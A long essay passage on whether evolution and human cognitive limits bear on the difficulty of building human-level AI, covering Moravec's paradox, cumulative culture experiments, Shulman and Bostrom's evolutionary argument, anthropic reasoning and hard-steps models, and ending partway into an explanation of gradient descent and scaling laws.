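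Wallace had also underestimated foragers. Like many Victorians, he ranked races by intelligence, and he claimed that "savages" had no words for abstract ideas and hunted with no more forethought than jaguars or wolves. An account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, quoted by the psychologist Steven Pinker in *The cognitive niche* (2010), shows how wrong he was. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn material from old termite nests to make thick smoke, and seal the other exits when they see smoke coming out. Then they listen at the ground for the animal and dig. Once, after digging had failed several times, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so that his companions could hear where the burrow ran.

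*Man and Natural Selection*, an 1871 reply to Wallace, pointed out that animals, like humans, have more brain power than they habitually use, since people can tame and teach them. A sheepdog, for example, can learn to respond to a dozen whistled commands, which wolves never needed to do.

Darwin's answer doesn't satisfy everyone. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that human intelligence still seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required, and proposes mate choice as the explanation. But that wouldn't affect the doubt about people's ability to build complex systems, since nobody thinks that prehistoric people chose their mates for that ability.

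### From hunting to mathematics

Pinker explains the puzzle with two hypotheses. One is that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a way of life that depends on reasoning and cooperation. Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison over many generations, but people can invent a trap or a way to remove the poison within one lifetime. Selection therefore favoured causal reasoning, cooperation with people outside the family, and language. Each makes the others more valuable. For example, someone who works out how to make a root safe to eat can tell a neighbour without losing the knowledge, and may get a favour in return.

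This explains why people can hunt animals, but not why they can do calculus. Pinker also hypothesizes that people extend their evolved abilities to new subjects by metaphor. "The meeting went from three to four" describes time as if it were a journey. The logic carries over along with the words. If a messenger has gone from Paris to Istanbul, he is no longer in Paris, and if a house has gone from Ann to Fred, it no longer belongs to Ann. Pinker suggests that people treat a variable's value like an object's position, and causes like pushes and pulls. They can do science by combining these ideas into more complex ones. Programmers use similar metaphors when they talk about moving a value into a register or pushing an item onto a stack.

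Part of his evidence comes from mistakes that children could not have copied from their parents, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" He also cites experiments in which spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. These findings make it likely that the mind connects space with more abstract subjects. They don't show how much people can come to understand through metaphor, so Chomsky could still be right that some problems are permanently beyond human minds.

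Pinker emphasises that people don't readily think like scientists. In most societies of the past, people had exact words only for "one" and "two" and estimated larger numbers. People's ideas about motion, before they are taught physics, resemble a medieval theory in which a thrown stone carries a force that gradually runs out. Large organisations don't come naturally either, and people tend to fill them with relatives and defer to whoever is in charge. Since building complex systems requires abstract reasoning and large organisations, it takes long training and many rules. But people can learn to build such systems, and have been teaching each other to do so for centuries.

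The premise that natural selection never favoured system-building is also too strong. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) points out that two or three million years of using technology have shaped human bodies, brains and minds. A bow works well only if the stave, string and arrow suit each other, so making one is system-building on a small scale. Selection may well have favoured people who were good at this, but it never favoured the ability to design artefacts that have billions of parts or that can think.

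### Why machines might overtake human builders early

The same evolutionary history suggests that machines could easily become better than people at building complex systems. If natural selection did little to improve an ability, the best humans may be far from the best possible, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults in intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a robot that Moravec had worked on, took about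 five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

Moravec explained the paradox by how long each ability had been evolving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easier than arithmetic because the brain is much better adapted to it. A person with billions of neurons needs a minute or more to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator with a few thousand transistors does it immediately.

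Building large systems is an even newer activity than abstract thought. The first electronic computers appeared only about eighty years ago, or roughly three human generations. Even if good programmers had always had more children than other people, natural selection would have had almost no time to act. By Moravec's reasoning, machines should therefore overtake people early in designing computers and programs. A hospital might then replace the people who write its software before it replaces the nurses who turn its patients. Progress in system-building would matter more than another victory at chess because, as Chalmers argues, a machine that is good at it can help make better machines.

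In his account of the brain, Tooby argues that evolution has explored only a "tiny and special subset" of all possible programs. Engineers could therefore create new kinds of intelligence that detect relationships people have never noticed.

However, Moravec's paradox is a weak basis for predictions. It rests on striking cases in which people and machines differ. Many other tasks are easy for both, such as recognising whether a light is on, or hard for both, such as predicting wars ten years ahead, and the age of the human ability doesn't explain why. Machine learning has also changed the order in which machines acquire abilities. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet programs have become very good at it because their builders could collect millions of photographs. Machines have been slower to learn physical skills, for which there is much less data. The amount of data available may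 therefore matter as much as the age of the ability.

Building systems also takes more than formal reasoning. An engineer may have to find out what a customer really wants, persuade a colleague to change a design, or judge whether a supplier is telling the truth. These tasks rely on social skills that evolved long ago, which by Moravec's reasoning should be hard for machines. A machine could become better than people at writing programs long before it could do the rest of an engineer's job.

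The two conclusions drawn from human evolution are compatible because they concern different steps towards full replacement. One is about whether people can build a machine that is good at building complex systems, and the other is about how that machine would compare with them. If people are poor at building such systems, the machine will be harder for them to make, but it won't have to be very good to surpass them.

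### The least intelligence that civilisation needs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says that humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were especially well adapted to it.

The people who built the first computers may have been only slightly more intelligent than the least intelligent species that could have done so. This would follow if intelligence evolved slowly and civilisation began soon after people were intelligent enough for it. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, or some 480 generations, so brains have had little time to improve since it began.

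Our species is about 300,000 years old, so people with large brains lived for a very long time without farming. Something else must have held them back, perhaps an unstable climate, small populations or a lack of accumulated knowledge. If so, they may already have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation when conditions allowed it to begin. Intelligence wasn't the only requirement either. A more intelligent species without hands might never have made tools. Pinker suggests that grasping hands, a diet that included meat, and group living all helped make the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh its drawbacks in human ancestors.

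Even if Bostrom is right, building a machine with human abilities may take much more intelligence than starting a civilisation. His claim is a better reason to expect that machines could surpass people, since it implies that intelligence well above the human level is possible.

People can't expect their brains to evolve much further. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the science writer Douglas Fox explains that larger brains need longer connections, which slow down signals unless they are also thicker, and thicker connections use more energy. Thinner nerve fibres save space but cause errors, because they have few of the tiny valves that produce signals, and these valves sometimes open at random. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. The neuroscientist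 Simon Laughlin doubts that there is an absolute limit on what brains can do, and expects diminishing returns instead.

These limits apply to brains made of neurons. Engineers can switch to a new technology when an old one reaches its limits, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts. People have also become more capable without better brains, by working together and storing knowledge in writing.

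### Making things that no individual could invent

Cumulative culture is the process by which people preserve, combine and build on improvements over generations, until they have technologies no single person could have created. This process makes the limits of one person's intelligence much less important.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for about two days before baking it. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining poison could cause harm after years of eating it. A cook who skipped a step would probably notice only that she had saved time. The women nevertheless have a safe method, because each generation copies the one before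 it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes Henrich's argument that the people who carry out such steps clearly don't understand the reasons for all of them.

Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna compare a society to a "collective brain". They argue that inventions come largely from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas, and depend less on rare geniuses than people think. Population size therefore matters. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a useful discovery in a given year, an isolated band of 100 people would average one discovery a century, while a population of a million equally intelligent people would average 100 a year. The larger population benefits fully only if people hear about each other's discoveries and copy them accurately.

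Laboratory studies broadly support this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which researchers asked chains of people to improve paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to each other, and in larger groups or groups whose members are only partly connected.

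Natural selection seems to have favoured the abilities that cumulative culture requires. *Communication for collaborative computation* reports that humans often do worse than apes on various mental tasks, but are far better at learning from others and working out what others are thinking. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that foraging made people depend on each other, which created strong selection for passing on knowledge and solving problems together. Modern engineering projects depend on the same abilities, so the claim that evolution never prepared people to build complex systems is much more convincing for a person working alone than for a large group.

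### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it better. They recruited 140 people, mostly students, in Lille, France. The device was a wheel with four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of twelve positions. The aim was to make the wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible.

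The wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the hub, which makes it easier to speed up, and if it is unbalanced in the right direction, which gives it a better start. The best wheel combines the two effects. Twelve positions on each of four spokes allow 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Their pay depended on both their own wheels and the next person's. To measure understanding, the researchers showed each participant ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

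In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements, the average speed of a participant's final wheel rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which shortened the run from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the improvement possible after the first generation. The average score for understanding hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

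In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory received one that covered both effects. People who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better but the other one worse, perhaps because the theory led them to try a narrower range of wheels. CNRS, the French national research organisation, concluded that copying allows technologies to emerge that no individual could have invented.

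Other researchers have challenged this interpretation. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon partly repeated the experiment and concluded that people's ability to reason about physical objects was important for improving the wheel. Högberg and colleagues then ran it a third time, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, but the written theories also improved, by about 0.4 points per generation on a four-point scale over the first four generations. Better theories correlated with faster wheels, while scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare them. If they are right, the people in Lille may have understood more than their scores suggested.

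They also doubt that the experiment shows much about how prehistoric people developed technology. Participants chose the positions of the weights on a computer screen, and often didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. They couldn't invent anything new, such as a fifth spoke. Causal reasoning may matter more for other tasks. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found that people who had never made a basket could make and improve one, and attributes this partly to their reasoning about cause and effect.

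Even if Derex and colleagues are right, their result applies to a kind of problem in which people can test an arrangement in less than a minute, get an exact speed each time, and make mistakes that do little harm. Designers of aircraft wings have similar advantages when they test models in a wind tunnel, but someone who builds a machine to advise governments has none of them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that people who copy a technique may be unable to adapt it when materials or conditions change, unless they know why it works. Building a new kind of mind would involve many such changes.

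### Weighing the record of what people have built

Natural selection for an ability is a reason to expect people to be good at it, but a lack of selection doesn't mean they are bad at it. People's skill at tasks that never helped their prehistoric ancestors varies widely. They are poor at mental arithmetic and at estimating probabilities, but they are very good at reading, with a typical adult able to read more than 200 words a minute, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old.

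What people have built should therefore count for much more as evidence than the fact that evolution did not select for the ability to build complex systems. Similarly, a runner's race time is better evidence of her speed than her lack of training. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds. The Boeing 747, which has about six million parts, first flew in 1969. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple introduced one with 134 billion in 2023. That is about 58 million times as many, an average of one doubling every two years.

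Human brains can't have evolved much in those 52 years, so the improvement came from better tools, larger organisations and accumulated knowledge. Complexity grew less than the counts suggest, because half of a 747's parts are fasteners and a chip repeats the same few designs many times. Even so, the counts show that the human brain doesn't set a fixed limit on the complexity of what people can build.

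The record of what people have built shows only that they can build things of similar difficulty. A high jumper who has cleared every height up to two metres may or may not clear 2.2 metres. A list of successes also leaves out projects that failed or remain unfinished. Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s. In 2010 biologists made the entire genome of a bacterium, but they had to put it into an existing cell because they couldn't build the rest of the cell.

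Aircraft and microprocessors may also be easier to build than minds for reasons other than their number of parts. Engineers can test a chip against a list of correct outputs, but nobody has a complete list of what a machine able to do all human work should do. The work of building such a machine may also be harder to divide among specialists than the work of building an airliner. People's success with aircraft makes it less likely that they are simply bad at building complex systems, but it is little help in estimating how much harder a mind would be to build.

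The machines that come closest to human abilities acquired most of those abilities through training, whereas engineers design an aircraft part by part, so these machines don't settle this either. Natural selection produced human brains without designing them, so people may be able to make a mind without being good at designing one.

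## What the evolution of intelligence shows about the difficulty of building it

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. Several writers conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead and learn from each other, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an early version of this argument from Moravec, who compared AI to aircraft in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should likewise give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". But Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, admitted that after thirty years of effort, human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

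Chalmers states the argument more formally:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" make it clearer what an opponent has to deny. Someone who thinks, as Wallace did, that a superior intelligence guided human evolution has to reject the first premise, and so does anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck. Few biologists today agree with Wallace, but luck is much harder to rule out.

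### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that a smooth path of small improvements led to it and that most planets with life would also develop it.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success suggests that designing intelligence isn't very hard. If a blind process found a design without extraordinary luck, workable designs can't be very rare, and engineers will probably find one by some method. This version depends on the premise that whatever isn't hard for evolution isn't extremely difficult for engineers.

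The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less of engineers, who could evolve intelligence without understanding how it works. These programs generate many variants of a design, test them, keep the best ones and vary those again. But the argument depends on computers soon being fast enough to do in a few years what took natural selection hundreds of millions of years.

### The cost of running evolution again

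Testing the variants usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain means running it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons to estimate the computation needed. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans add almost nothing to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

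Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons 10^9 times faster than they run in life. The speed it needs is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the number of FLOPS for one neuron, which depends on how detailed the simulation is. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are as follows:

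| Detail of the simulation | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, simplified | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a slip, because the same inputs give 10^34, a thousand times more. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. They concluded that a century of such progress would not be enough. The correction makes this conclusion slightly stronger, because getting from 10^16 to 10^34 at that rate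 would take about 120 years.

In 2025, the largest published estimates of the computing used in a single AI training run were around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The least demanding simulation in the table would take about 600 trillion times as much, and still 600 billion times as much if training runs became a thousand times larger. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, that simulation would use more energy than humanity currently uses in 300 million years.

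Engineers simulating evolution could avoid some of its waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In dangerous surroundings an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which. To fit into the largest training runs of 2025, engineers would have to reduce it by about 15 orders of magnitude for the least demanding simulation in the table and about 25 for the most demanding.

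The estimate also leaves out the bodies and surroundings of the simulated animals. If they needed a physically realistic world, the simulation could take far more computation. If robots in the real world were used instead, important steps might take millions of years, because robots couldn't go through generations any faster than animals do. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

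Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, suggests starting artificial evolution partway through, with something like the first large multicellular organisms. This would skip billions of years of evolution, and such organisms are still simple enough for people to understand much of how they work. Hannun wanted more research on artificial evolution, but acknowledged that evolutionary algorithms had so far brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that people usually did better by designing systems themselves. Other learning methods don't re-run evolution, so the resources evolution used are not a minimum requirement for AI.

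All these figures assume that copying evolution on one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers who copied the process should expect to need about a million attempts.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Nobody can tell how often evolution produces intelligence just from the fact that it did so on Earth. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever developed human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence were common. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

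According to *Observer selection effects*, every intelligent species would have lucky coincidences in its past, such as the right chemistry and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps. This selection effect can hide odds as low as one in 10^1000 of intelligence evolving on a given planet, but only if there are enough planets for it to evolve somewhere. The observable universe has far too few, though the whole universe may be vastly larger or even infinite.

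Moravec's comparison with flight has a weakness. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and people would exist to observe this whether or not flight was easy to evolve. But if human intelligence had failed to evolve, there would be no people to observe the failure.

### Whether one's own existence is evidence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

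Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all the people God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Suppose you then see that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

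Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is ½.

The answers differ because SSA compares what fraction of observers would be in your position, while SIA compares how many would be. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, since they all come from planets where it evolved, however rare those planets are. SIA gives an overwhelming reason to think it does. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life instead of one in 10^1000, roughly 10^1000 times as many planets will have observers like us,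 and SIA favours that hypothesis by the same factor.

That makes SIA very convenient for the evolutionary argument, but also hard to believe. If biologists had evidence that made the "hard" hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the "easy" one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. SIA also implies that infinitely many observers like us certainly exist if there is any chance that they do. SSA has a problem too, because its answers depend on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have found themselves in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at ½.

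Even SIA doesn't favour worlds where intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on Earth, and no aliens have colonised the planet. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would see either of these things. SIA therefore favours worlds in which civilisations are common but don't spread through space. Shulman and Bostrom report Katja Grace's argument that this should make people less confident that anyone will build AI powerful enough for interstellar travel, since such AI could help civilisations spread.

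### Animals that became intelligent separately

Someone who rejects SIA needs evidence beyond what the selection effect guarantees. The effect guarantees that every step necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or in other branches of the evolutionary tree. When unrelated lineages develop the same ability independently (convergent evolution), the ability is probably not very hard to evolve.

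The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and can learn, communicate by visual signals and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

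Learning, memory and tool use therefore can't have required an astronomical stroke of luck after the first nervous systems appeared, at least if these animals do such things in roughly the way our ancestors did. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from simple nervous systems.
- The step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to the human level is hard.
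- The common ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend.

Biologists could underestimate how hard a trait is to evolve if many lineages inherited part of it from a lucky ancestor. Eyes have evolved in many lineages and look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If opsins were extremely hard to evolve, biologists could not tell from the number of lineages with eyes. The early nervous system may also have had an unlikely feature that made intelligence easier to evolve later. A shared environment could mislead biologists too. Birds and mammals both diversified after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, so a single accident may have helped intelligence evolve in crows, elephants and humans.

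The step to human-level intelligence is the biggest gap in the evidence, because no other living species has reached that level. Humans reached it first, and may have kept other species from doing so by occupying the niche of the dominant tool-user and causing mass extinctions.

Building intelligence probably takes more than adding hardware, because the arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* compares animals by the size of their brains. Slugs and worms manage with about a thousand neurons, the smartest insects have a million, and animals with near-human behaviour have about a hundred billion. But an African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human, and nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement.

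*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how luck could have supplied the missing arrangement. In its model, intelligence has one part that evolution can improve easily and another that it is very unlikely to produce. For a long time, a crude substitute does the hard part's job in a narrow range of situations, and the easy part evolves to work with it. Then the hard part appears by chance and replaces the substitute. In that case, chimpanzees could share most of the machinery of human intelligence, but their existence would not be evidence of how difficult the rest was to evolve. There is no biological evidence that this happened, but convergent evolution doesn't rule it out.

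### What the timing of evolution can reveal

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from how long it took on Earth. Humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. If intelligence typically took much less time, people would probably find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes much longer, it rarely evolves before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, and when it does, it tends to evolve late. Carter concluded that it most likely takes much longer, and that intelligent life is very rare.

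His model includes a small number of "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The chance that n hard steps all happen within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where they all happen within the habitable period T, the fraction that finish by an earlier time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. If evolution on Earth took 4.4 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the fraction is 0.8ⁿ. With seven hard steps, 21% of the successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, but with a hundred, only about one in five billion would have. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and evolution completed everything between them without special luck.

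The timing of the evolutionary steps reveals almost nothing about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. One lock normally takes ten hours on average and another takes a million years. In the successful attempts, each of these two takes about a quarter of an hour on average, because a lock that hard is about equally likely to open at any moment. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit Earth's history as well as one with odds of one in ten.

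The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago, which is recent in the Earth's history. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, then under the model there is only about a half-percent chance that any of the other four also fell within those 6 million years. The late changes that made human brains different therefore probably include at most one hard step, but one would be enough to defeat the evolutionary argument.

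Evolution could also quickly reach a dead end on most planets without our being able to tell from our own history. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most kinds can never develop into human-level brains, and whichever kind appears first prevents the others from evolving. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, but its history on those planets would look ordinary. Engineers could get stuck on a bad design too, but they can more easily abandon it and start again.

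### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question Carter's starting point in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in Science Advances in 2025. Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence should have arrived much later than its typical evolutionary timescale. Earth scientists have suggested several reasons, the best known of which involves oxygen.

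The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's level, and the atmosphere reliably reached that only about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. An industrial civilisation that burns fuel needs more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. On this account, people appeared late because Earth could not have supported them earlier, and each evolutionary step may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

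Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and the average gap between them is about 0.84 billion years, which fits Carter's model well. But a step can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to take it may have filled the available niche or changed the environment so that no other could follow. For instance, organisms that released oxygen destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

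Tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other animals, and Neanderthals may have had human-like intelligence before they disappeared, perhaps because of competition from our own species. If they did have it, the step to human-level intelligence may have happened more than once, though Neanderthals were such close relatives of ours that they are much weaker evidence of this than an intelligent octopus would be.

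Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *Life Without Hard Steps?* replies that roughly three to nine hard steps still explain most of the relevant facts about life's history, or fewer if some of that time was spent waiting for suitable conditions. Observations of other planets could eventually help test the model. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare, even on planets with life.

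For AI, the kind of luck involved matters. If the slow build-up of oxygen was improbable, intelligent life could be very rare for reasons that don't affect engineers, since computers don't need oxygen. The same is true of luck with the Earth's orbit or geology. A lucky accident in the design of brains would be far more worrying for engineers, who might need the same accident or an equally good idea. The evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore more useful than its narrow range suggests, because it covers the evolution of complex brains from simple nervous systems, which is closer to the engineers' problem than the origin of life is.

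### What engineers would have to contribute

Even if human intelligence was not hard to evolve, rerunning evolution would take far too much computation without enormous savings. The evolutionary argument therefore still needs the premise that engineers can solve problems that are not hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this premise has to come from outside the argument. They add that someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument at all, because engineers might then solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

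*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It also suggested that existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough. On that view, researchers lacked knowledge of what to program, and the fact that animals are intelligent isn't enough to provide it.

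The history of flight gives some reason for optimism about building intelligence. Engineers didn't have to repeat evolution's trials, because they could study lift in isolation and ignore everything else a bird does. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers the objection that engineers could hardly expect to build a flying machine quickly, since evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. That would have been a poor prediction. According to the essay, the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight was a better guide to when flight would arrive.

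But flight is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. A mindless process also releases energy by nuclear fusion in the Sun, but physicists still have no working fusion power station. They understand fusion well, but the Sun holds its fuel together by its enormous gravity, which no power station can copy. Evolution likewise had resources that engineers lack, including an entire planet and hundreds of millions of years in which to test designs.

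Engineers have far less time than evolution had, but they have foresight and can borrow from one design when they make another, which evolution mostly cannot do. How far these advantages make up for the lost time depends on how good people are at designing minds, an ability that natural selection never favoured. Evolution's success makes it somewhat more likely that workable designs exist for people to find, but it is not evidence that people are good at finding them.

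## Building machines without understanding how they work

Natural selection produced the brain without anyone understanding how it works. Animals varied, and the test was whether they left descendants. Engineers train machines in a similar way. They need a procedure that searches through possible programs and a way to tell which ones do better, but they don't need to know how the winning program works. This is the main reply to the argument that human minds are too limited to build machines that do what people do.

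### One step of training

The most common search procedure is gradient descent. Suppose someone wants a program that predicts taxi fares from distances, but doesn't know how taxi companies set their prices. The program multiplies the distance x by a number w and adds a number b, so its prediction is wx + b. Both numbers start as guesses, say w = 2 and b = 1. The first example in the data is a trip of 3 kilometres that cost £11. One training step then goes as follows:

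1. Prediction: the program outputs 2 × 3 + 1 = £7.
2. Loss: a formula scores the error. With squared error, the loss is (7 − 11)² = 16.
3. Gradient: calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For w it is 2 × (7 − 11) × 3 = −24, and for b it is 2 × (7 − 11) = −8. Both are negative, so increasing either parameter would reduce the loss.
4. Update: each parameter moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

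The rule for the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number the engineer chooses. With η = 0.01, w rises to 2.24 and b to 1.08. The program now predicts £7.80 for the same trip, and the loss has fallen from 16 to 10.24. A second step lowers it to about 6.55. Many pairs of numbers fit a single trip, but a few hundred trips of different lengths are enough to separate the fixed charge from the price per kilometre.

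A language model learns in the same way, with billions of parameters instead of two. It takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all the parameters in a single backward pass through the network. Nobody has to write down any grammar or know how people understand sentences.

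Engineers then usually train the model further by trial and error. The model produces several answers, a test or a human rater scores them, and engineers adjust the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs only a way to score answers, not examples of correct ones.

### What builders can and cannot predict

Engineers can often predict how low the loss will go before they train a large model. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at this one:

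L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

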